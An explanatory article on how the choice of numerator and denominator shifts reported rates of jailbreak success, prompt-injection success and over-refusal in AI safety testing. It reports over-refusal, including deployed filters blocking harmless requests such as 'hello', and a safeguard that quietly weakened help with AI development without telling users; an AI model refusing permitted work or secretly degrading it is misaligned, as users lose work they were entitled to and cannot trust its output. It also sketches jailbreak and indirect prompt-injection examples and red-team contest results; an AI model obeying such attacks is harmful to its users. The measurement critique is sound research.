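# How the choice of denominator changes reported rates of unsafe AI behavior

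## What a rate of unsafe behavior is made of

AI safety testers usually report their results as a rate. When a developer writes that an attack on its model "succeeds 5% of the time", testers have divided the number of cases that ended badly by the number that could have. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) surveyed 210 safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule) and found that 166 of them, or 79%, rely mainly or only on the share of cases that pass or fail.

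A rate of unsafe behavior is the number of unsafe cases (the numerator) divided by the number of all cases considered (the denominator). Testers choose what to count in each, so two teams with identical results can publish very different percentages if they use different denominators.

### Attacks, refusals and judges

Most of these tests concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which write a reply to a piece of text called the prompt. Developers train the models to decline some requests, such as a request for instructions to build a bomb. A reply that declines is called a refusal. A high refusal rate is good only when the requests are harmful. When a model declines a harmless request, such as explaining how to "kill" a frozen computer program, researchers call this failure over-refusal.

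The glossary of the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the user tries to get around the restrictions on the system's outputs. For example, the user who failed to get the bomb instructions might ask again, this time inviting the model to play a film villain who explains the device. Prompt injection exploits the way applications join text from untrusted sources to instructions from a more trusted party, since the model may follow the untrusted text instead. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to summarize the day's email, and one message tells the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. NIST classes this as indirect prompt injection because the attacker planted the text where the assistant would read it, without ever addressing the assistant directly. Testers count different outcomes for the two attacks, because a jailbreak usually ends in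 harmful text, whereas an injection often ends in a harmful action by an agent, meaning a model that can use tools such as email.

A goal is one harmful thing that the attacker wants, such as instructions for making a bomb or the forwarded contents of someone's inbox. An attempt is one try at getting it, which produces one response or one run of an agent. Someone who asks for the bomb instructions in ten wordings has one goal and makes ten attempts.

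Somebody then has to decide whether each attempt worked. The judge may be a person who reads the response, a rule that searches it for phrases such as "I cannot", or a second language model with written scoring instructions. This is often hard, because a response can open with a warning and then supply what the user wanted. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) scores each response twice from 0 to 2, once for whether it treats the harmful behavior as acceptable and once for whether it helps anyone carry it out. In nine of its eleven categories of harm, a 2 on either scale makes the response a violation, so a reply that condemns a crime and then gives working instructions still counts as unsafe. Other testers use different criteria, and *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds no consensus among researchers on how to judge success.

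### Unsafe cases over eligible cases

With these terms, a rate of unsafe behavior has a simple form:

rate = unsafe cases ÷ eligible cases, under stated conditions

Eligible cases are the ones that count under the testers' rules. The conditions include the model version, any filters around the model, the attack, the number of attempts allowed, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the model's replies to the same prompt vary.

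A count of failures means little without a denominator. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of automated driving. A fleet that covers more miles has more chances to crash, so its crash count does not measure risk unless it is divided by the miles driven. Likewise, a chatbot with more users has more opportunities to fail in public, even if it is no less reliable than its rivals.

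Every case counted in the numerator of a rate must also be counted in the denominator. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), which presents a Chinese-language safety benchmark, computes the refusal rate over all records and the unsafe-response rate only over records with a settled label, safe or unsafe. Its over-refusal indicator is an exception to the rule because it leaves disputed records out of the denominator but may count some of them in the numerator. The indicator can therefore exceed 100%, and the paper calls it an index instead of a rate.

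### One log, three rates

Under these rules, testers can report different rates from the same results, as an invented example shows. Testers send a model 100 harmful requests and make ten attempts at each, for a total of 1,000. Sixty requests never produce an unsafe response, thirty produce one each, and ten produce five each, for a total of 30 + 50 = 80 unsafe responses. The model refuses 840 times. Of the 160 other responses, 80 are unsafe and 80 are vague, wrong or harmless.

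| What the rate counts | Numerator | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 80 successful attempts | 1,000 attempts | 8% |
| Requests | 40 requests that broke at least once | 100 requests | 40% |
| Responses that were not refusals | 80 unsafe responses | 160 responses that were not refusals | 50% |

All of these figures are correct, so a developer could accurately publish the 8% and a critic the 50% from the same file. A company that expects another thousand attempts of the same kind can use the 8% to predict about 80 unsafe responses. The 40% applies to a persistent user, who would get an unsafe answer to four in ten of the requests by trying each one ten times. If the company's staff review only the responses that were not refusals, they can use the 50% to predict that half of what they read will be unsafe.

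A reader who has only one of the percentages cannot work out the others. If eight of 100 requests led a model to behave unsafely on every attempt and the other 92 never did, the unsafe rate would also be 8% of attempts, but only 8% of requests.

Such figures are usually called attack success rates (ASR), but papers define the term differently. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, define ASR as the share of goals for which at least one attempt works. In the same month, Maple and colleagues defined it as a share of responses. For the invented log, ASR is 40% under the first definition and 8% under the second.

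### What a rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) uses an analogy from medicine to explain when two such rates can be compared. Suppose 65% of the patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. The difference is a fact about the patients in the trial. The claim that the new treatment is better concerns patients nobody has observed, and the trial only provides evidence for it. Statisticians call the figure from the trial an estimate, and the quantity it estimates in the wider population an estimand.

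Suppose next that the researchers had followed the patients on the new treatment for two years and the others for three. Both percentages would be sound estimates, but one would estimate two-year survival and the other three-year survival. Anyone alive after three years was also alive after two, so the shorter follow-up would favor the new treatment, and a larger trial would not make the comparison fair.

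Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons between AI systems, and between attacks, often have this defect. In their framework three things fix what an attack success rate estimates:

- the success criterion, which states exactly what kind of response counts as a success;
- the distribution of goals, meaning the whole population of harmful requests that the test requests stand for;
- the conditions, such as what the attacker knows, what resources the attacker has and what rules apply.

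A further choice, called aggregation, is how to turn the outcomes of several attempts into one verdict on a goal. The 8% and the 40% in the invented log share the same criterion, goals and conditions. They have different estimands only because they differ in aggregation. The 8% estimates the chance that a single attempt works, and the 40% estimates the chance that at least one of ten does.

On this account, two rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two requirements. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the estimands are worth comparing. The leading example of a failure is a published comparison of two attacks in which one had 392 chances per request and the other had one. The second, measurement validity, is that each test measures its estimand. A test fails this requirement if its requests are a poor sample of the intended population (some "harmful" test requests turn out to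 break no policy), or if the judge applies a criterion other than the stated one.

A criterion can be measured precisely and still be badly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues remark that testers could define an unsafe response as one that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure it without error, but they would learn nothing about safety.

*New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, makes a related distinction for test scores in general. It separates a model's accuracy on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Evaluators often publish one number without deciding which they mean. The estimate may be the same for both, but it is more uncertain for the wider universe because it depends on which questions the benchmark happened to include. A clear difference between two models on the benchmark may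 therefore not be clear on the wider universe. In the invented log, 40 of the 100 requests broke in ten attempts, which is an exact count for those requests. If they are a random draw from a much larger pool, the share of the pool that would break could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 50%.

The framework's developers accept that it does not apply to every kind of adversarial testing. Many testers are looking for a failure that nobody had foreseen, and for them one success is a result whatever the denominator. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) raises a different objection, that the diagnosis is qualitative and identifies unsound comparisons without measuring how much evidence they lack or showing where more data would help. This gap matters to anyone planning a test, but it matters less to someone comparing two published percentages, because larger tests do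 not reduce a mismatch between estimands, just as following more patients for two years does not produce a three-year survival rate.

### Errors by the judge

Mistakes by the judge concern the numerator. In the invented log the testers made 1,000 attempts whatever the judge thought of them, and a careless judge changes only the 80. (The 160 responses that were not refusals are a partial exception, because somebody also had to decide what counts as a refusal.)

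The numerator can still vary widely depending on how responses are scored. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages for which models have little training data. Across 150 pairings of a request with a model, a rule that looks for refusal phrases counted 144 successes (96.0%), while a language model with detailed scoring instructions counted 4 (2.7%). Many responses contained neither a refusal nor an answer. For one of the three models, 31 of the 50 final responses just translated the request back into English.

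For the simplest case, with one attempt per goal and a judge whose error rates are constant, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected size of the distortion. Let α be the true success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Then:

expected reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

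In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each. On one system, it recognizes 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 30% of the failures, so the expected reported rate is 60%. On the other, it recognizes 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, so the expected reported rate is 46%, 14 points lower.

Anyone who knows the two error rates can solve the formula for α. This correction dates from 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models as judges. In practice the error rates are hard to estimate. Maple and colleagues checked their automated judge against human labels and found that it missed 16.4% of the violating responses and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If those rates held for every response, a perfectly safe system would score 37.9%.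 Yet the overall unsafe rate under attack in their benchmark was 18.65%, which the correction would turn into an impossible true rate of about −42%. The judge must therefore err less often on the benchmark's responses than on the labeled sample, and Maple and colleagues caution that its errors may vary with the attack, the type of harm and the system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that when errors vary like this, applying the same correction to two models can itself bias the comparison between them. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers report the judge's performance separately for each system and each attack.

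A judge's small errors can inflate the reported rate much more when the denominator is goals rather than attempts. Nguyen and colleagues consider a hypothetical judge that wrongly flags 1% of failed attempts, independently each time. With 50 attempts per goal, it would mark about 39.5% of goals as broken even if every attempt failed. A tester who divided by attempts would report 1% from the same verdicts.

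## Which harmful requests are counted

The denominator depends on which harmful requests testers include, which they decide before a judge's mistakes can change the numerator. Testers usually write or collect more requests than they need and then discard some, such as duplicates, requests that look harmless on a second reading, or requests that models answer without any attack. Each of these filters can raise or lower the final rate even though the model stays the same.

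### Writing and collecting requests

Test requests come from people, language models and older test sets. In *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) reviewed the sets that jailbreak researchers were using and found many unsuitable requests. One set asked for ideas for getting high on marijuana edibles. Edibles are legal in many places, and GPT-4 readily answered. If the judge counts that answer as unsafe, the rate goes up. Another set asked for classified information about nuclear weapons, which no model should have seen in training. No attack can extract information the model never learned, so that request lowers the rate by adding one to the denominator and nothing to the numerator.

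Duplicate requests also change the rate. AdvBench, a popular set written by a language model, has 520 requests, 24 of which ask for instructions for making a bomb. A model that fails only on those 24 has an unsafe rate of 24 ÷ 520, or 4.6%. If the testers merge the 24 requests into one, the rate falls to 1 ÷ 497, or 0.2%. A model that fails only on a topic that appears once would score 0.2% either way. Duplicates therefore give some topics extra weight that nobody chose. To avoid this, Nguyen and colleagues used a subset of 50 AdvBench requests from which earlier researchers had removed duplicates and near-duplicates.

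Souly and colleagues built their own set, StrongREJECT, with stricter rules. They wrote 70% of its 313 requests themselves and took the rest mostly from older sets. The requests cover six kinds of harm that all the providers they checked prohibit, with at least 50 requests for each. Every request had to differ from the others, be detailed enough for a person to grade the response, and be simple enough for a moderately capable model to answer. A person with internet access also had to be able to write a good answer within an hour. This last rule lets researchers publish the responses without spreading dangerous knowledge, but it also limits the set to requests whose answers are easy to find. A model's score is therefore weak evidence about requests for rare and dangerous expertise.

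Under the final rule, a request was included only if the latest models from the major providers refused it. This excludes questions like the one about marijuana, but it also excludes any plainly harmful request that one of those models answered without an attack, which is arguably the most serious kind of failure. Because of this selection, the models used as the filter start with a near-zero rate of unsafe answers when there is no attack, an advantage that models released later don't have.

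No single set has taken StrongREJECT's place. Developers now rely heavily on private sets that they revise between releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report on safety and capabilities that it published with its model Claude Opus 5, describes a test with harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic warns that the scores of older models differ from those in earlier cards because it has updated the evaluations. Academic researchers still use the older material. In October 2026, for example, Nguyen and colleagues drew their requests from AdvBench and scored some of the responses by StrongREJECT's instructions. Public sets have the advantage that outsiders can read the requests and check that they are harmful.

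### An audit of 160 requests

Chouldechova and colleagues made such a check on a set of requests that Chu and colleagues published in 2024 for a large comparison of jailbreaks. The set has ten requests for each of 16 categories taken from the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Chu and colleagues first sent all 160 requests to the models without any attack. Depending on the model, between 31% (Llama 2 7B Chat) and 52% (Vicuna 7B) of them already "succeeded". In a few categories, including adult content, the rate reached 80% to 94%.

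A high reported rate of unsafe responses could mean either that the models were very unsafe or that the requests were not very harmful. In the adult content category, Chouldechova and colleagues found questions about how the subscription model of adult websites works and how people who make adult content manage their online presence. Answering these questions would not violate any provider's policy on any reasonable reading.

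They then checked each of the ten requests on political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force when Chu and colleagues ran their tests. The policy prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. For one request, complying would clearly have violated the policy. Seven were borderline and two were harmless.

Most of the problems came from how the requests were worded. Many began with "Can you" and left out details that a model would need to do the forbidden task, so a natural answer was "yes, tell me more". In response to a request for campaign materials for various demographic groups, Llama 3 offered to help and asked which groups, apparently assuming the campaign was for marketing. The one request that was clearly a violation was about how to target undecided voters with AI-generated political messages,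 and Llama 3 refused it.

Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that the borderline verdicts are debatable. OpenAI's policy also included a rule not to "facilitate" the prohibited activities, which, read broadly, might cover even general advice about using AI in a campaign. OpenAI has changed the policy several times since, so a request's eligibility can depend on which version is used.

Harmless requests inflate every rate that anyone computes on the set, because they stay in the denominator for every model and every attack, and a helpful model answers them. If h is the share of harmless requests, and the model answers all of those, then:

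reported rate = h + (1 − h) × unsafe rate on the truly harmful requests

Suppose 30% of the requests in a test set are harmless, but answering them still counts as a failure. A model that answers all of the harmless requests and fails on 5% of the harmful ones has a reported failure rate of 30% + 70% × 5% = 33.5%. If an attack raises its failure rate on harmful requests fivefold, to 25%, the reported rate rises by less than half, to 47.5%. A flawless model would score 30%, so the set would rank it below an overcautious model that refused every harmful request and some harmless ones too.

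Chu and colleagues concluded that jailbreaks were especially effective on political activities, where they succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's explicit prohibition. Chouldechova and colleagues call this conclusion misleading. Only one of the ten requests clearly violated the policy, so a rate above 80% must come mostly from answers that the policy may have allowed.

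A high rate on unmodified requests does not prove that a set is faulty, since some models comply with plainly harmful requests. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Vicuna 7B complied with 12 of the 50 unmodified AdvBench requests according to a judge with detailed scoring instructions, and with 15 according to a rule based on refusal phrases. The results for Llama 2 7B are more informative, because it complied with none of the 50 according to any of the three judges, yet its rate on Chu and colleagues' set was 31%. The two studies used different judges and settings, which may account for part of the difference, but the contents of the requests are a more likely explanation for most of it.

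### Requests that the model first refused

One apparent remedy is to drop every request that the model answers without an attack. *GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM* (2026) takes this approach with LLaDA, a language model that refines a whole passage in steps instead of writing it word by word. The researchers first sent LLaDA the AdvBench requests, then attacked only the 93.65% that got a harmless response. On the full set of 520, that leaves 487 requests and removes 33.

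LLaDA was unsafe on 33 of the 520 requests before any attack. If an attack worked on 20% of the remaining 487, or about 97, the reported rate would be 20%. But someone who wanted harmful answers could get them on those 97 requests and the first 33, which is about 130 of 520, or 25%.

For a single model the difference is modest. It can become large when testers apply the rule to two models, because each model then has its own denominator. In the following invented example, testers send the same 100 harmful requests to a cautious model and a lax one:

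- The cautious model answers 5 requests unmodified and refuses 95. An attack then works on 19 of the 95.
- The lax model answers 50 requests unmodified and refuses 50. The attack then works on 5 of the 50.

The cautious model had also refused all 50 requests that the lax model refused, and only 2 of the 19 successful attacks on the cautious model involved those requests.

| Which requests are eligible | Cautious model | Lax model |
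|---|---|---|
| Those that the model itself first refused | 19 of 95 (20%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Those that both models first refused | 2 of 50 (4%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| All, counting those answered without an attack as unsafe | 24 of 100 (24%) | 55 of 100 (55%) |

With separate denominators, the lax model looks twice as safe as the cautious one. It refuses only the most blatant requests, which are also the hardest to get answered through an attack. The cautious model's denominator also includes 45 subtler requests, which account for 17 of the 19 successful attacks. The lax model answered those 45 without being attacked, so its worst failures are excluded from its denominator, which improves its score.

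A related rule puts the condition in the numerator instead. *Amnesia* (2026) presents an attack that alters a model's internal activity while it writes. Its success rate is the share of all prompts that the model refused before the attack and does not refuse under it. In the invented example, that would be 19% for the cautious model and 5% for the lax one. A model that answers half of all harmful requests without the attack cannot score above 50% under this rule, even if the attack overcomes every refusal.

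Both rules suit the narrower purpose of comparing several attacks on one model. A researcher doing this wants to know what each attack adds, and requests that the model would have answered anyway make the differences between attacks harder to see. In such a comparison, the denominator is the same for every attack. To compare models in this way, testers can keep only the requests that all the models refused, as in the second row of the table, and report separately how many requests each model answered without an attack.

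Selecting requests based on one refusal is unreliable, because a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Llama 2 refused all 50 unmodified requests in Nguyen and colleagues' main test. When they sent each request 100 times, half of the requests produced at least one response that the judge with detailed instructions rated unsafe.

### Attacks that worked before

Testers can select attacks as well as requests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a public contest run by the company Gray Swan, in which 464 people tried to mislead AI agents by indirect prompt injection. Excluding exact repeats, 8,648 of the 271,588 attempts on 13 models succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

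These figures also depend on which attempts were counted. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to send it to the judges, and they sent in only 67,634. Dziemian and colleagues divided by all attempts, which gives an overall rate of 3.2%. Dividing by the attempts sent in would have given 12.8%. They also removed only exact duplicates, so near-copies remained. One group of 63 almost identical attacks worked in 21 different scenarios.

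The researchers then built a benchmark from only the successful attacks, taking up to nine for each pairing of a model and a scenario, for a total of 2,679. When they ran these attacks again on all the models, the rates rose steeply, to 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% for Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the weakest model in the contest by a wide margin, but on the selected attacks its 45% rate was lower than those of Qwen3 and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%).

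The contest's denominator includes beginners' failures and experts' first drafts, while the benchmark's includes only attacks that worked at least once. Neither is a sample of the attacks an agent would face in ordinary use. The benchmark is easier to repeat on a new model, and it uses the same attacks on every model that can process them, whereas contestants could choose their own targets.

A model's measured attack success rate depends heavily on which models the selected attacks had originally beaten. The 44 attacks in the benchmark that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 worked on Opus. If the benchmark included only the attacks that had beaten Qwen3, Opus would have a success rate of 0% against it, whereas if it included only those that had beaten Opus, the rate for every other model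 would be above 40%. The actual benchmark contains more attacks that had beaten weaker models, because contestants had found fewer ways to beat the stronger ones. It includes 344 attacks that had beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro, almost eight times as many as had beaten Opus.

When retesting each model in the contest, the researchers also left in the attacks that had already beaten it. At least half of the 44 that had beaten Opus worked again, accounting for at least 22 of its roughly 67 failures. A model that was not in the contest faces no attacks already known to beat it. Dziemian and colleagues later added one such model, Gemini 3 Pro, which failed 16% of the time, against 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The repeated attacks cannot explain this gap, because even if all 344 that had beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro worked again, it must still have failed on about 37% of the others.

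A newer version of the benchmark also filters attacks by whether they worked on several of the target models. For its tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used attacks from a later round of the contest, which had 28 new scenarios. After removing duplicates, it selected 1,130 attacks that met this condition. An attack that exploits a weakness in only one model is unlikely to be included, so a model with an unusual weakness can look more robust than it is.

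Anthropic also flags the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro as not directly comparable, because that model was in the competition that supplied the attacks. Contestants could adjust their attacks until they worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they couldn't do this with Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released months later. The attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 was 2.0% within 15 attempts. The comparison therefore probably makes Gemini 3.1 Pro look worse than it would on attacks developed elsewhere, though the size of the effect is unknown.

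The contest now runs regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the company Reflection, lists rounds from late 2025 to August 2026. Gray Swan plans new scenarios and new target models for each round, so scores from different rounds have different denominators even under the same benchmark name.

### The mix of categories

Most sets cover several kinds of harm, and the headline rate is an average over them:

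overall rate = sum over categories of (share of requests in the category × unsafe rate in the category)

Testers choose the shares, or weights. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, shows their effect. Anthropic reports a harmless response rate, the percentage of harmful requests to which the model gave no harmful help. It was 97.84% for Mythos Preview and 99.27% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview therefore failed on 2.16% of harmful requests, about three times the 0.73% for Opus 4.6.

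Anthropic attributes the overall gap of 1.43 points almost entirely to one category, illegal and controlled substances, which it had just added to the test. Mythos Preview failed on more than 25% of those requests and Opus 4.6 on fewer than 5%. For a difference of more than 20 points to produce such a small overall gap, the category must have held no more than about 7% of the weight. Without it, the two models would have had nearly the same overall failure rates.

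A second test supports this explanation. On a harder set that has no requests about illegal substances, the rates were 99.14% for Mythos Preview and 99.19% for Opus 4.6, a difference within the margin of error. But the harder set is also only in English, and on the standard set the gap between the models was smaller in English (0.73 points) than in Arabic (1.81 points), mainly because Opus 4.6 did worse in English than in the other languages. An English-only version of the standard test would have halved the reported gap, even with the new category included.

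In this case the weights determine how large the gap is. If each model fails less often on some types of request, the weights can also determine which model has the lower overall failure rate. Suppose model C fails on 25% of requests about drugs and 0.5% of all others, while model D fails on 5% of requests about drugs and 1% of all others.

| Share of requests about drugs | Model C fails | Model D fails |
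|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| 7% | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 5.4% | 1.8% |

Both models are the same in every row, but C is safer on average only when requests about drugs make up less than about 2.4% of the set. Above that share, D is safer.

Testers can unintentionally change how much each topic counts toward the average. For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic split its tests on self-harm and disordered eating into two categories and merged two tests on child safety into one. If every category counts equally, splitting a topic in two doubles its influence on the average. The later card for Claude Opus 5 shows a similar pattern. Its harmless response rate was 96.34%, compared with 97.46% for Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic attributed the difference mainly to illegal substances and disordered eating.

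Some models are not tested on every category. Three models in the Gray Swan contest could not process images, so they faced only 29 of the 37 scenarios, which excluded every scenario in which an agent operates a computer through its screen. Gemini 2.5 Pro was weakest in those computer scenarios, where attackers succeeded in 16.2% of attempts, compared with 8.9% in scenarios where it called software tools. Dziemian and colleagues note that it would still have ranked last without the computer scenarios, but by a much smaller margin.

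No set of weights is correct for every purpose. Equal weights are simple, but they treat a rare catastrophe and a common nuisance alike. Chouldechova and colleagues add that the categories may differ in difficulty. If a set combined easy requests about adult content with hard ones about hate speech, a higher failure rate on hate speech would reflect the harder requests. They regard comparing categories as clearly reasonable when the requests in each are distributed like those people really make. By that standard, requests about drugs would probably count for very little in a rate for Mythos Preview, whose users were security specialists, and for much more in a rate for a model open to the public.

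## How over-refusal depends on the harmless requests chosen

To measure over-refusal, testers send a model requests they consider harmless and count how many it declines. The rate depends heavily on how closely those requests resemble harmful ones. Testers have even more freedom in choosing this denominator than the harmful one, because nearly everything people ask is harmless. Hardly any model declines to give a pancake recipe, so a set of such requests would produce a rate near zero. Toxicology students' questions about nerve agents would produce a much higher rate for the same models.

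### Harmless requests that look harmful

The best-known over-refusal sets consist of harmless requests that look harmful. XSTest (2023) is a small handwritten set in which a word such as "kill" often has an innocent meaning. It also includes truly harmful requests in similar wording, so that a model cannot do well on both kinds by answering everything. For OR-Bench (2024), a language model wrote harmful requests and rewrote them as harmless ones, and other models removed any that still seemed harmful.

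Newer sets control more precisely what makes a request look dangerous. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) puts alarming words in innocent settings, such as "shoot" in competitive gaming, "morphine" in academic chemistry or "liquidate assets" in venture capital. It also pairs harmless requests for a factual explanation with harmful requests for advocacy or persuasion that name the same event or institution. A model that reacts to single words will refuse many requests of the first type. To handle the pairs correctly, a model has to distinguish the requests by task rather than topic.

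Most of these sets test each request on its own. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) argues that they can measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, but not whether a small change of wording would reverse its decision. The study therefore tests groups of paraphrases. If such reversals are common near the boundary between answering and refusing, two sets with the same questions in different words could give different over-refusal rates.

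Models differ widely in how often they refuse harmless requests near the boundary with harmful ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models on OR-Bench and found over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70%. Llama 3 8B complied with only 0.30% of the harmful requests but refused 11.12% of the harmless ones. In one case it declined to create a website because the site would feature "debatable content".

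Across the 21 models, over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03). The paper concludes that a model's refusal rate provides essentially no information about its vulnerability to attack. That conclusion is too strong, because a sample of 21 models is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.46 to 0.41. Some models rarely complied with harmful requests but often refused harmless ones, while others seldom refused harmless requests but complied with substantially more of the harmful ones.

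A low over-refusal rate can also mean that a model fails to detect danger. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen biological sequences, some of which encoded toxins. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to engage with 76.4% of the toxins and 6.6% of the harmless sequences. The cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8% and 37.6%. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three, engaged with every sequence, so its over-refusal rate was 0%. But it allowed every toxin, and the only sequence it didn't allow was harmless.

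### One model on several harmless sets

Developers usually report over-refusal rates close to zero. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gives results for a general set of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, covering the same 16 policy areas and seven languages as its harmful set. Over-refusal rates ranged from 0.01% for Claude Fable 5 to 0.59% for Sonnet 5. These rates are for the models alone, without the filters used with them in practice. On Anthropic's chat website, where each conversation includes a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), the rates ranged from 0.47% to 1.54%.

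The card also has results for narrower sets, including 300 harmless requests about elections and 61 cybersecurity tasks for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Testers ran each cybersecurity task ten times. Anthropic describes these tasks as sensitive but permitted. They include running network-mapping tools, testing websites for vulnerabilities and analyzing the output of a penetration test, in which a company has its own systems attacked to find weak points. The table adds the results from *BioFirewall* for comparison.

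| Harmless requests | Outcome counted | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | Refusal | 0.00% | 0.33% |
| Sensitive subjects in 16 policy areas | Refusal | 0.59% | 0.35% |
| Cybersecurity tasks in Claude Code | Anything but success | 8.45% | 0.18% |
| Biological sequences | Refusal | 37.6% | 6.6% |

Sonnet 5 refused none of the harmless election requests but failed on one in twelve of the cybersecurity tasks, so its apparent over-refusal depends on which set is used. Opus 4.8 had almost no trouble with the same cybersecurity tasks. How close a request lies to the boundary therefore depends on the model as well as the request, and no set is equally hard for every model. The two sets also differ in more than topic, because the cybersecurity tasks gave the model tools and a different system prompt.

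Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 succeeded on 91.55% of these tasks. The remaining 8.45% is not strictly an over-refusal rate, because an agent can fail without refusing, for example by misusing a tool. Some responses also fall between refusal and help. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a judge to place responses on a five-step scale, from a direct answer to a shutdown that rejects even safe related requests. The second step covers hedged or incomplete answers, which one tester might count as failures and another as compliance. Refusals probably still explain much of the 8.45%, since Anthropic says in Sonnet 5's system card that the model over-refuses more than its predecessor on the Claude Code cybersecurity tests.

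The figure is also less certain than it would be with 610 independent runs. Repeated runs of one task tend to end the same way, and five tasks that failed every time would be enough to produce a failure rate of 8.2%. If all runs of a given task ended the same way, the test would effectively have only 61 results, and the true rate on similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 18%. Even 4% is well above the plausible range for elections, where zero refusals on 300 requests make a true rate above 1% unlikely.

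The published percentages do not quite fit a denominator of 610. One failure in 610 runs would give a success rate of 99.84%, but Anthropic reports 99.82% for both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Anthropic may have excluded some runs or averaged the results differently.

### From requests to sessions

Fable 5 had the lowest over-refusal rate on the general set, 0.01%, but many people complained about blocked requests after its release in June 2026. Most of the blocks came from the filters around the model, which the general test left out. When these filters detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, they pass it to a less capable model, originally Opus 4.8, and notify the user. Anthropic says in its release announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that the filters sometimes catch harmless requests but trigger on average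 in less than 5% of sessions.

Besides including the filters, this figure has a different unit. A session can contain many requests, and one trigger is enough to count the whole session. If each request has the same chance p of triggering a filter, independently of the others, then in sessions of n requests:

share of sessions with a trigger = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each request had a 0.25% chance of triggering the filter, the filter would trigger at least once in 0.25% of sessions with a single request, 4.9% of sessions with 20, and 22% of sessions with 100. The announcement gives no session length, so readers cannot convert "less than 5% of sessions" into a rate per request or compare it with the 0.01%.

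In practice, filter triggers are not independent across a user's sessions, because people tend to ask about the same subjects every day. If everyone had the same number of sessions, and the 4% of users who worked in biology hit a filter in every session while nobody else ever did, the average rate would be 4% of sessions, but each user's own rate would be either 0% or 100%.

Some users reported triggering the filters in nearly every session. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes one whose Claude Code sessions almost always switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn, even when the only input was "hello!". The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* identifies the user as Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling. Other customers filed bug reports after triggering the filters with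 a security architect's résumé and with laboratory management software. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, complained that Fable 5 rejected anything even loosely related to her field, including a request to read a blog post, according to *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the filters also kept several independent organizations from fully testing the model.

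Complaints like these have no denominator, so they cannot show how common the problem was. But they are consistent with Anthropic's average if the triggers were concentrated among people in a few professions.

Another of Fable 5's safeguards weakened the model's help with building advanced AI systems without telling the user. Anthropic estimated its effect at about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations (quoted in Willison, 2026). If those organizations sent 0.1% of all traffic, including all the affected requests, the safeguard would affect 30% of their traffic. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the hidden restriction on his work "appalling" (Fortune, 2026).

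### Refusals added by constitutional classifiers

Anthropic had earlier tested similar filters, called constitutional classifiers, on real traffic. It trains them on examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a version for chemical weapons on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Anthropic's chat website. The classifier increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

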